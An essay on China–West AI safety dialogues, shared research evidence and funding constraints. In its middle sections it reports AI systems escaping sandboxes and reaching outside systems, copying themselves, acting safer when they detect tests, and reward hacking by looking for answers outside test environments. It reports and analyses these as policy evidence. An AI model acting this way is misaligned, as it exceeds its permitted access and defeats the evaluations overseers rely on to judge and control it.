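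The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. The Safe AI Forum organised it with Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the meeting's subject as misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. In the resulting "Shanghai Consensus", the signatories asked developers to provide safety assurances before releasing their strongest systems. They asked governments to agree on red lines that other countries could verify, and to invest in AI that is safe by design.

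The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, co-hosted by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its signatories predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Their requests had become almost as specific as a regulator's checklist. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests before release and, if necessary, a delay. They also asked developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities, and to remove high-risk biological knowledge from the training data of open models. They wanted companies that synthesise DNA to be required to screen their orders.

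The London text is mostly about misuse by criminals and terrorists. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears near the end as a later danger. The simplest explanation for the shift is that hacking abilities had improved quickly. But misuse by such groups is also the risk Beijing and Washington can most easily agree on, since neither wants a small criminal group able to shut down a power grid. If the scientists emphasized misuse partly for that reason, they gained a better hearing but gave less attention to loss of control, the problem that worries many of them most.

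### From unofficial talks to a presidential agreement

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have a narrower subject, AI in national security, and have run for longer. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds since October 2019. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that discussions advanced haltingly until 2024 as the two countries' strategic differences grew, and that agreement may be easier on social questions than on military ones.

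Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* credits participants in these talks with producing parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreeing to stress human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. In May 2024, the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a similar principle, that people and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

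The unofficial talks came before that agreement, and the participants included former officials who knew whom to call. But there is no public evidence that negotiators took the idea or its wording from the talks. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes the agreement to the official meeting in Geneva, and the idea is simple enough for two governments to have reached it unaided. The talks may well have helped by showing each side that the other's experts found the principle acceptable, but this is a guess about unpublished conversations.

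The presidents' agreement has been slow to take effect in practice. In May 2026, eighteen months after it was reached, Sun Chenghao of CISS was still proposing detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, and an extension to other nuclear powers.

### Objections and replies

A sceptic can fairly say that the people at these meetings already agree. The participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and he also signed in London. If the same convinced scientists meet every year, the meetings persuade few new people. Advocates can reply that their case doesn't depend on changing minds, because a scientist who is already worried may still come home with better arguments and a specific proposal that foreign experts have endorsed. This is reasonable, but it implies a smaller effect than changing minds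 would have. Comparing what first-time participants said before and after a meeting would help measure the effect.

Joint statements are also not binding. After the Beijing meeting named its five red lines, Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* reported that government advisers at the Boao Forum, a large annual conference in southern China, were calling on the state to set red lines for AI. Their main worries were jobs and data security. The London signatories seem to have recognized this weakness of joint statements, because they asked for a "legal compact" on testing and delayed release, not only voluntary promises.

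The defence of such a statement is that someone with more power can use its wording. Early warning thresholds were on the agenda in Venice in September 2024. Five months later CnAISDA, whose leading figures included Yao, proposed such thresholds in Paris. He may have carried the idea from one to the other, although it was also circulating elsewhere.

Visible foreign ties also carry risk for Chinese scientists, though for senior people it looks small so far. Tsinghua University publicised the London statement in Chinese and English, and Xi Jinping wrote a letter praising Yao the year after Yao helped to start the dialogues. But Yao is about as well protected as a Chinese scientist can be. A 30-year-old researcher without a permanent post might reasonably decline the same invitation, and nobody would hear about it. The risk also comes from the United States. The American government added the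 Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List a year after the academy co-hosted the red-lines meeting, though there is no sign that the meeting was the reason.

Some participants, Chinese and foreign, may come mainly for the prestige. The best evidence that prestige isn't the whole explanation is a passage on open models in the London statement. The signatories considered delays "particularly important" for the strongest open models, because nobody can recall a model after its release. Chinese companies rely heavily on open releases, so Yao and Zhang had little obvious to gain at home by signing.

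Chinese experts also care about who sets the terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views Concordia AI summarised in May 2026, warned that China wouldn't accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States had defined alone. IDAIS partly meets this concern, since Chinese scientists helped found it and two of its five meetings took place in China. But an American organisation still runs it, with at least some American money, so IDAIS would be in a stronger position if Chinese institutions shared the running costs.

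### Unofficial talks after the official dialogue

For two years after the Geneva meeting, the American and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risk. Unofficial meetings were among the few places where people from the two countries could discuss it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, called the two-year gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

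The gap began to close in May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. At their summit in Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

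This leaves unofficial talks with less need to stand in for official ones and more technical work to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the official dialogue as well as the trade talks, have agreed to report incidents but have not publicly defined what counts as one. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is a Yuyuan Tantian commentary whose author spoke to core participants in the unofficial talks and to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It lists the questions that come next: which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, and which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information. Scientists who have spent years comparing definitions could draft answers for the negotiators to accept or reject.

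Unofficial groups can also raise subjects that the governments neglect. In May, Bessent described the purpose of the talks as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which could leave little room to discuss loss of control. And they can keep meeting if the official channel freezes again, as Brookings–Tsinghua and IDAIS did through the last freeze.

The latest reports on the November round predate it, so whether it took place is unconfirmed. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business publication Caixin that future talks cover what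 developers must do before they release a system.

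## The case for shared evidence and a good example

Scientists who come home from a dialogue still have to persuade others. A more modest view is that outsiders should publish results that Chinese laboratories can check for themselves, and take the precautions at home that they would like others to take, rather than try to persuade anyone in China directly. Neither requires a grant or a Chinese partner, so officials have much less to suspect.

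Wagner thought this approach less likely to backfire than foreign funding. He expected objective demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour to be especially valuable in China, because they can persuade people despite a lack of political trust, which translated essays can't. He also thought Western conduct mattered. If America announced a "Manhattan project" for AI and talked of outracing China, he expected China's leaders to start thinking about AI in the same way.

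### Why a reproduced finding needs less trust

Suppose an American researcher argues that advanced AI systems will learn to behave well only while someone is watching. A listener in Hangzhou has to judge both the argument and the speaker, who may have commercial or national reasons for wanting Chinese companies to slow down. If the researcher instead publishes a test, with the questions, code and scoring rules, the listener can run it on a Chinese model. Failing to find the effect would weaken the claim. If the effect does appear, the American's motives hardly matter, because the listener has seen it firsthand.

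The Hangzhou group comes to own the work in the same way. Its members have their own data and can write their own paper. They can answer an official's questions about the experiment because they ran it, and they can change the test where they think the American made a mistake. An official who reports the result to a superior cites a Chinese university. The idea still came from abroad, but Chinese researchers control the work and now have their own reason to continue it.

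Some trust is still necessary. Choosing what to test reflects a view about what is dangerous, and two groups can agree on a number while disagreeing about what it means. The approach also fails if the original researchers withhold details that others need. Chinese scientists have complained that American companies do this.

### Two studies from Fudan University

That complaint came from a group at Fudan University in Shanghai that studies whether AI systems can copy themselves. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that systems built on two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves. OpenAI and Google had tested their own leading models for related skills and considered the risk low.

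A larger study followed three months later. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models from American, European, Chinese and Emirati developers, including Shanghai AI Lab. They told each system to replicate itself onto a second machine it could reach, and counted a success only if a separate, working copy was running there at the end. Each model had ten attempts, and eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

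This main result concerns ability, since the researchers had asked for the copying. OpenAI and Google had also used different models and narrower tasks, so the Fudan result doesn't show that they mismeasured their own systems. But the Fudan group publicly told two leading American companies that they were too relaxed, which doesn't fit Wagner's suspicion that Chinese researchers mostly echo Western ideas.

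The references show clear foreign influence. Pan and colleagues cite risk assessments by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the American evaluation group METR, and the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit. They also cite the IDAIS red-lines statement from Beijing, which covers self-copying. That statement reached at least one Chinese laboratory, although the group might have chosen to study self-copying anyway. The group complained that earlier studies hadn't released enough of the software that lets a model plan and run commands. It published its own, so a sceptical laboratory in California can check the result.

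Three of the same researchers also studied how models behave when tested. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models behave more safely when they detect a safety test. They had noticed this by accident during a routine test of an Alibaba model. They then gave two published sets of harmful requests to 17 models, most of them Chinese, and varied how much each model could learn about the testing. The models ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters.

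Larger models were more likely to mention a test in their written reasoning, and the smallest almost never did. Models with a record of earlier tests were more than twice as likely to mention one, and on average they gave safer answers. Yet DeepSeek-R1, with such a record, mentioned a test about nine times in ten and still answered most of the harmful requests. Fan and colleagues cite studies by Anthropic and the British group Apollo Research, OpenAI's testing methods and documents from Britain's AI Security Institute. They also cite a 2024 article in *Science* that Yao wrote with Bengio, Hinton and others.

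Other groups have since found similar results in newer models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Neo Research study in which Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. In October 2026 Fangcun AI published results that 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026) reported alongside Apollo's audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Fangcun's tests, a recent DeepSeek model showed signs of recognising a test in 77% to 95% of cases when the safety conflict was obvious, and in 25% to 67% when the task looked like ordinary engineering or research. Apollo's figure for Astra was 41%, up from 28% for the previous generation. The tests differ too much to rank the models by these numbers, but officials in Beijing no longer have to rely on an American company for evidence that the problem exists.

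### Replication, parallel discovery and imitation

Chinese papers can resemble Western ones for different reasons. Some are replications, in which researchers ask somebody else's question again by the same method to see whether the answer holds. Fudan's work on AI self-replication is partly a replication because it follows the companies' general procedure, but it uses a more complete task and reaches a less comforting answer. A good replication adds evidence even if the researchers would never have thought of the question themselves.

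Parallel discovery, in which two groups reach a similar result independently, is stronger evidence because the groups are less likely to share a mistake, but it is also harder to prove. At an event around the 2026 World AI Conference, Labenz saw a Chinese presentation on confining hazardous knowledge to particular parts of a model so that developers could switch them off. Cognitive Revolution compares it to a method that Anthropic and the company AE Studio published that month. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but a paper on the underlying technique had been public since 2024, and Labenz could find no written version of the Chinese work to check.

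Chinese companies' own training problems are a better example. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews the technical papers these companies published in 2026 and finds widespread accounts of reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds an unintended way to score well on a task. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems early in testing. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all described agents looking for answers outside the test environment, and Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that no patch could remove the problem entirely. The engineers knew the Western term for the problem, but they could see it in their own systems without relying on Western research.

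Imitation means copying the subject or form of foreign work without checking anything. The Chinese company pledges that mirror the Seoul commitments come close to imitation until the companies publish tests. Research can cite Western papers without being imitative. A more useful criterion is whether it could have contradicted the foreign work it follows. *DeceptionBench*, a Chinese set of tests for deception that Cognitive Revolution pairs with Apollo's research, could have done so because it measures how AI models behave.

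Outsiders who publish evidence generously can't count on Chinese companies to do the same. Colville found that several Chinese developers withhold details of their safety tests. Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws that its model had found, and now says on its website that future findings will go through state databases.

### The International AI Safety Report

Officials rarely read technical papers or rerun experiments, so they need a summary they can rely on. The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a jointly owned summary. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated expert advisers for the second edition, published in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The printed list of nominators includes China but not the United States. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the senior advisers.

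Subject specialists comment on early drafts. The nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil-society groups then review a combined draft, and the writers decide what to change. The nominees give only technical feedback and the report recommends no policies, so a government can take part without committing itself to anything. The report has a chapter on loss of control, and one of the main developments it lists for the year is that models more often distinguish tests from real use. A Chinese official can therefore find the Fudan group's subject in a document that China's nominee had the chance to criticise.

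But the ownership is lopsided. The British government holds the copyright and provides part of the secretariat. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was the only member of the writing group from a Chinese organisation. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but no company from mainland China. Unless DeepSeek and Alibaba have already declined, asking them to review the next edition would be an easy improvement.

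### How Western conduct looks from China

Outsiders set an example whether they mean to or not. According to Cognitive Revolution, one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent read and report on the American safety debate every day. The agent's findings are often discouraging for anyone who wants China to be cautious.

Talk of a race is the most obvious problem. When several American companies called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, President Trump responded, "We're leading China in AI, and frankly I want to keep it that way" (AFP, in Hürriyet Daily News). That same month Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig 2026). The rivalry would exist without such language, but a Chinese scientist who recommends restraint has to explain why China should slow down when the American president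 says he wants to stay ahead.

Limits on Chinese access to technology make safety arguments look self-serving. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that China worries about "security" becoming a tool to restrict its development. Chen made a similar complaint in an official magazine, warning that leading countries may invoke national security to impose technology controls, monopolise standards and keep their models closed (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). An American company may have good reasons to keep a model closed, such as preventing criminal misuse. But Chinese companies still lose access, and people who hear Trump say he wants to stay ahead can't easily tell which restrictions are about safety.

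Weakened promises could do similar damage. Cognitive Revolution compares the Chinese companies' lack of safety frameworks with Anthropic's policy, which no longer contains firm commitments about what the company will do if its models reach certain levels of danger. The comparison is Labenz's, not one he attributes to a Chinese official, but a Chinese company under pressure from foreign campaigners could easily and fairly make it in reply.

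American companies have set a better example with disclosure. In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly described embarrassing security failures by their AI agents, although no comprehensive federal law required it. Colville points out that Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The American companies' example isn't perfect, because OpenAI disclosed the worst incident only after the victim had.

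### Chinese responses to the incidents of summer 2026

That victim was Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test left their sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and broke into the site. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. 新智元 told Chinese readers that Claude had reached the real systems of outside organisations in three of those runs.

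Chinese regulators took up the incidents quickly. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, listed five security challenges from AI at a press conference. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang cited models that had bypassed sandboxes and entered real systems as evidence that advanced AI might escape control. This concern is much closer to what foreign safety researchers call loss of control than to content policing.

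Chen, writing twelve days later, focused more on what foreign models could do to China. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to critical infrastructure. His article listed six risks, from political rumours to military change. Loss of control was not one of the six headings, and he attributed the danger of cyberattacks to the countries and organisations using the models.

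The incidents also reached party officials through a Chinese scientist. Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing safety institute, wrote about them on 30 September in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School. According to Colville, Zeng used OpenAI's and Anthropic's troubles to argue that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until its makers can guarantee control of it. He warned of an AI "Chernobyl moment". Neither company had asked him to argue this, but their disclosures gave him recent examples, which is roughly what advocates of shared evidence hope for.

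Official concern predated the incidents, so they can't be its only cause. In May, three Chinese agencies had already issued rules for AI agents that mentioned "operational loss of control". The incidents probably made the concern more urgent. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that such "warning shots" had helped make the subject a higher priority, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In October, ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, announced an "Alignment & Preparedness" department. On 1 December, an article in People's Daily described safety and controllability as increasingly a precondition for AI's high-quality development.

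Foreign tests of Chinese models are less welcome. In the same list of challenges, Wang accused unnamed countries of producing misleading test reports to discredit other countries' AI. A case from August shows why Chinese companies might agree. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reported a claim by Frontier Security, an American company, that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British-made sandbox. According to Colville, the sandbox was misconfigured and already allowed access to selected websites, one of which Kimi visited. That is still worth knowing, but it is much less alarming than a breakout. If foreign testers publish their exact set-up, Moonshot or a Chinese state laboratory can settle such a dispute by rerunning the test.

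### Caution or catching up

The most serious weakness of this approach is that outsiders can't choose what lesson people draw from their evidence. Chen drew two at once. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, reports that he called for a platform to supervise AI safety and regular guidance on risks, but also for more research on chips, development frameworks and other core technology. This makes sense from a security minister's position, because a country whose rival has a tool that might break into the power grid will want rules for such tools, and probably also a better tool of its own.

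Evidence of dangerous abilities is the most likely to encourage a race, because an ability such as finding software flaws is useful to whoever has it. Evidence of failed control should be safer to publish, because a company gains nothing from an agent that ignores its operator and competitors have little reason to copy the fault. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate. An agent that gets out of a sandbox shows skill as well as a failure of control, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American systems are dangerous to depend on and that China needs stronger ones. Chinese experts also disagree about superintelligence. According to Colville, while Zeng was urging restraint, Tang Jie of Z.ai had named superintelligence and AI that improves itself as his company's goals.

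Outsiders can improve the odds somewhat by publishing control tests that run on freely available models, along with any remedy they have found. A laboratory can then learn something about safety without first building a more powerful system. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open models because a system can't copy itself independently if it depends on a company's remote server. Relying on open models is awkward for researchers who want developers to stop releasing their strongest ones, but if every strong model were closed, Chinese scientists would have to take many more Western findings on trust. Publishing enough detail for others to repeat a dangerous result can also help people who want to misuse it, so some tests are suitable only for laboratories that can keep them private.

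The Standard reports that Chinese authorities have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Tse told Reuters would be the first of its kind. If the rule requires developers to prove that a person can stop an agent, it would be better evidence of caution than any speech, although the work on chips would presumably continue either way.

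## The case for paying for careers

If a rule requires that a person be able to stop an AI agent, someone has to test whether that is true, and the people who do this need salaries. Some advocates of outside support think salaries are the main shortage. They believe that plenty of capable Chinese engineers already find AI risk plausible, but very few can make a living working on it.

Lao Mein's *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023) makes an early and blunt version of the argument. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who worked for small companies in China, had talked to coworkers about AI risk. Most of them said it sounded interesting and that they would consider moving if a company working on it "was paying a lot", then went back to their tasks. They didn't deny the problem or play it down. Lao Mein concluded that they needed someone to hire them for this work more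 than they needed further persuasion.

By this account, foreign supporters had been offering the wrong thing. Much of the promotion of AI safety in China came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the rationalist community around LessWrong, which studies how to reason well. Lao Mein thought effective altruism repelled Chinese engineers and rationalism was unnecessary. In Lao Mein's view, the engineers considered volunteering foolish, because anyone whose time was worth something would sell it, and an American student's wish to change the world childish.

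Lao Mein proposed dropping both and hiring people. Lao Mein guessed that ten new graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would do more to build a field than ten expatriates in Beijing trying to organise one. Pay of $50,000 to $100,000 a year would be high for someone with a doctorate and would make others take the subject seriously. In a follow-up post, *AI Safety in China* (2023), Lao Mein argued that overpaid researchers would tell their friends, the field would gain status, expert opinion would shift, and officials who rely on experts would eventually follow. Lao Mein valued this effect on opinion above the research itself.

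At the time, Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates. One Chinese founder, Zhu Xiaohu, had been funding his group's research himself, and he wrote in the comments that lack of money was slowing it down.

All of this is based on conversations and guesses, and one reader complained that the first post offered almost no evidence. Lao Mein also wanted a job in the field, after one semester of graduate study, and so stood to gain if foreigners accepted the argument. That is a reason to discount the salary advice a little, but it also makes Lao Mein a fair example of the people the posts describe.

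### Disagreement in the comments

In a long comment under the first post, someone who hadn't lived in China since 2015 disagreed, citing the many young Chinese people they knew who cared about equality, freedom and altruism. The magazine *Sanlian Life Week* (三联生活周刊) had interviewed the commenter about AI safety, and the interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Another reader pointed to the Confucian ideal of worrying before everyone else does. Lao Mein replied that parents and teachers privately tell children not to take such talk seriously.

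Neither of them had survey data, and China is large enough for both to have described their friends accurately. The magazine's readers also don't contradict the coworkers, since both groups were friendly to the idea and reading an interview doesn't require giving up a salary.

Algon, another commenter, raised the harder problem that many people would say they'd switch jobs for good pay but couldn't do good work. Field-building elsewhere had already drawn complaints about weak recruits. A reader who seemed to know the Chinese efforts well thought they lacked money and especially talent. If so, more money for salaries would mostly raise the pay of the few people who can already do the research, at least until new ones finish their training.

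Someone else remarked that what the coworkers said they would do is close to what Westerners actually do. This weakens Lao Mein's cultural explanation but supports the argument about jobs. If engineers in California also go where the pay is, the main difference may be that California has employers hiring for safety work.

### The gap in 2026

By October 2026 the Chinese field was much larger, but Nick Corvino, who had lived in Beijing, reported a similar complaint in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He had met ambitious people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but had no obvious way to do it outside an underfunded PhD track and a handful of posts. The subject remained "more of a hobby". He called the main bottleneck "not ideological but material" and wrote that independent safety work in China has "basically no money".

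Corvino's remark that there is "basically no money" is about independent work. Technical research at universities is evidently funded: *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 20 of the 28 main Chinese research groups identified by Concordia AI were at universities. It also notes that no available figure shows how much money reaches researchers outside established institutions, so Corvino's remark is an informed impression and not a measurement.

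His figures for charity in general are firmer:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Donations in 2023 | about $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Billionaires, by Forbes's count | 539, worth $2.2 trillion | 989, worth $8.4 trillion |

The Chinese donation figures match *Giving China 2024*, a report by a Tsinghua institute and the data company Yishan. Corvino himself estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, and he predicts well over $1 billion within a year, once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public and made many of their shareholders rich.

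One or two interested Chinese billionaires could pay for a safety field. But in 2023, 37% of Chinese donations went to health and 25% to education, while about 10% went to scientific research. The 2016 Charity Law encourages this pattern by requiring charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, which makes familiar causes the easy choice. Corvino quotes Article 4, the explicit clause on Communist Party leadership, as part of the 2016 law, but according to EconoTimes that language was added in a 2023 amendment. Scientific research is still an accepted cause, and a Chinese donor who endowed safety posts at a university would be giving in a familiar way.

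### What the law requires of foreign donors

Foreign foundations face a different statute, the Overseas NGO Law. NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Managing the Activities* records that the Ministry of Public Security was its main drafter. It took effect in January 2017, and the legislature amended it that November. The Beijing Public Security Bureau's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2018) gives an English text of the original version. It applies to foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside the mainland, and it lists science among the fields in which they may work. They have two routes:

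1. A foundation can open a representative office. It must have been active abroad for more than two years and must find a Chinese body willing to supervise it, and then it registers with the police. Every year the supervising body has to approve its projects and spending, and the police inspect it.
2. A foundation without an office can run "temporary activities" with a Chinese partner. The partner obtains any approvals it needs, files the plan with the police at least 15 days ahead, and receives the money in its own bank account under separate accounting. The activity can last up to a year, after which the partner has to file again.

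ChinaTalk summarises this, broadly correctly, as registering an office or working through an approved partner. The statute limits partners to state organs, officially recognised "people's organizations", public institutions (which include state universities) and registered social organisations. Companies aren't on the list, so a safety start-up couldn't act as the partner for its own grant, and neither could a social enterprise registered as a company.

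A foundation that uses neither route may not pay for work in China. The Chinese text of Article 9 bars unregistered foreign non-profits from funding any organisation or person to carry out activities in the mainland. The English version, which ChinaFile prints beside it, bars only funding for activities on the foundation's "behalf", which could mislead a donor into thinking that an arm's-length research grant is allowed. Article 32 binds the recipients as well. Police who suspect a breach can question people, enter premises, copy documents and look into bank accounts.

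When a reader asked in 2023 how the Chinese government would respond to a well-funded hiring project, Lao Mein answered that it would most likely do nothing. That may have been a fair guess about officials' interest in AI risk, but a project funded by a foreign foundation without the required paperwork would have broken a law that was already six years old. The Chinese researchers would have been at greater risk than the donor.

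The law seems to have changed who pays for Chinese civil society. In research cited by ChinaTalk, Shawn Shieh of ODI, a British charity, found that many non-profits in China had once received 80–90% of their income from foreign sources, but received the same share from Chinese sources in the years after the law. Chinese philanthropy was growing anyway, so the law may not explain the whole reversal. The finding also describes organisations that survived the change, and a new safety group would have no established Chinese donors to fall back on.

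### The price of fifty researchers

At Lao Mein's rates, 50 researchers would cost between $2.5 million and $5 million a year. That is only about 0.4% to 2% of Western AI safety philanthropy, which Corvino estimates at $250 million to $600 million. The real cost would be higher, because researchers need computers and offices, and because Lao Mein put starting pay for the best machine learning graduates at more than $100,000. But even three times the higher figure would be only 6% of Corvino's lowest estimate.

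The law is a much tighter constraint. If a foundation in California wants to pay for these 50 people at the imaginary university in Hangzhou, the university has to agree to be its partner, put its name on a police filing, keep separate accounts and do it all again every year. Doubling the budget wouldn't make the university more willing. A researcher with a three-year project would depend on three successful filings. The police can also stop the work if they decide that it threatens national security or harms China's "national and social interests", which are broad terms for a subject that overlaps with cyberattacks and weapons.

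The articles on funding set no ceiling, so size alone doesn't make a grant illegal. Corvino sensibly judges that officials in Beijing would still be unlikely to permit foreign funding on a large scale. Fellowships outside the mainland look easier, since the law covers activities inside it. A foundation could pay a Chinese researcher to spend a year in London or Singapore, but that would provide a year of training without creating a job to return to.

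These rules don't apply to Chinese donors. Chinese charities received 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion) for scientific research in 2023, and the 50 salaries would take at most 0.25% of that. So the Overseas NGO Law can't explain why so little Chinese charitable money goes to safety researchers.

### What each payer gets

The state funds the most posts, but they are in institutions with wider responsibilities. At CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, safety competes with other work. ChinaTalk treats Shanghai AI Lab as the closest to an exception. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. A few people in such places can have great influence. But a state employer is unlikely to pay for research on a question before officials consider it important, and Corvino recalls that in 2019 AI safety ideas still sounded like science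 fiction.

Companies fund work on problems that get in the way of a product. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. If that held for nine companies, it would mean 45 to 90 people in all, and 50 new researchers would be a large addition. The two run a training community in China and want to place their own staff inside companies to fix faulty training tasks, so they have a service to promote. Their choice of problem still illustrates what companies will pay for. An agent that learns to cheat on its training tasks is a worse product as well as a safety concern, so a company's managers can justify the expense of fixing it.

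Published test results are another hint of how much companies spend on safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch day. Companies may well test in private, so these figures are better evidence of how little they disclose than of how little they test.

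Customers pay a third group of researchers, who work at firms that sell safety services. Much of this market is help with paperwork. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a reporter posed as a student start-up and asked online sellers to handle an AI product's filing with the Cyberspace Administration. The sellers quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000, or about $2,000 to $11,000. The filing needs a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, so the fee may be good value for a small company. Some cities also subsidize companies that have completed the filing.

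Larger firms do more technical work. RealAI tests models by attacking them and often publishes safety research. The developer Zhipu says it uses services from NetEase, a Chinese internet company, to check models for dangerous capabilities before release. But RealAI wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had. Another firm, BotSmart, forecasts that the Chinese AI safety market will reach 242 billion yuan by 2028, which ChinaTalk doubts.

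These firms have customers who must buy, which philanthropy can't easily create. But the regulator decides what those customers must buy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content, so an engineer who joins such a firm to study loss of control may spend most of the week on blocked words. The mandatory standard for agents could change that quickly if it requires tests of whether people can keep control of them.

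Foreign funders are the most likely to pay for research on strange or unpopular questions, since Western philanthropy has done so before. Their grants also expose recipients the most, because the recipient's name goes into a police filing even if nobody announces the grant. A new graduate has to consider how the grant will look to their next employer, which in China may well be the state.

### Pay and motive

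A researcher who needs a salary can still be sincere. Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen earns $70,000 building recommendation systems and believes loss of control is a serious danger. A safety job at $70,000 lets her act on that belief without a pay cut. A job at $140,000 would attract her too, but it would also attract colleagues who think the subject is silly. Lao Mein wanted to overpay because high pay confers status, which may be right, but overpaying makes taking the job much weaker evidence of belief. An employer who wants to know what applicants care about would do better to match industry pay, or go slightly below it, and accept losing some of the strongest candidates.

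A sincere researcher can also depend on foreign money. The Shenzhen engineer might care deeply about the work and still return to recommendation systems when a foreign grant ends, because she has to pay rent. A less committed colleague with a permanent contract at a Chinese university would continue. A salary from a Chinese institution therefore does more to make the work independent than screening applicants for conviction.

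Some screening does harm. Lao Mein complained that effective altruists wanted to hire only people who would never work on making AI more capable, and said Chinese researchers found this repugnant. China has few safety jobs, so anyone who promises this gives up the obvious fallback, and people without savings can't afford to.

Paying people to work on safety can also clarify beliefs they already hold. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found that several prominent scientists recognised the dangers, though they had other jobs and were sometimes fuzzy about the details. Someone paid to spend 40 hours a week on loss of control, with colleagues who disagree, should end up with a clearer view, but it might not be the one the funder hoped for.

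### Whose belief is missing

Budgets depend on what the people who control them believe, even if money looks like the bottleneck to an engineer. China has billionaires, well-funded ministries and companies that spend heavily on AI, and any of them could pay for 50 researchers. CMLKevin and Sun heard from company employees that project leads prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities, and that slowing development seems too costly. These companies can afford more safety staff, but their managers think the money is better spent elsewhere. Lao Mein may have been right that the coworkers didn't need persuading, but wrong to infer that the people who control budgets didn't either.

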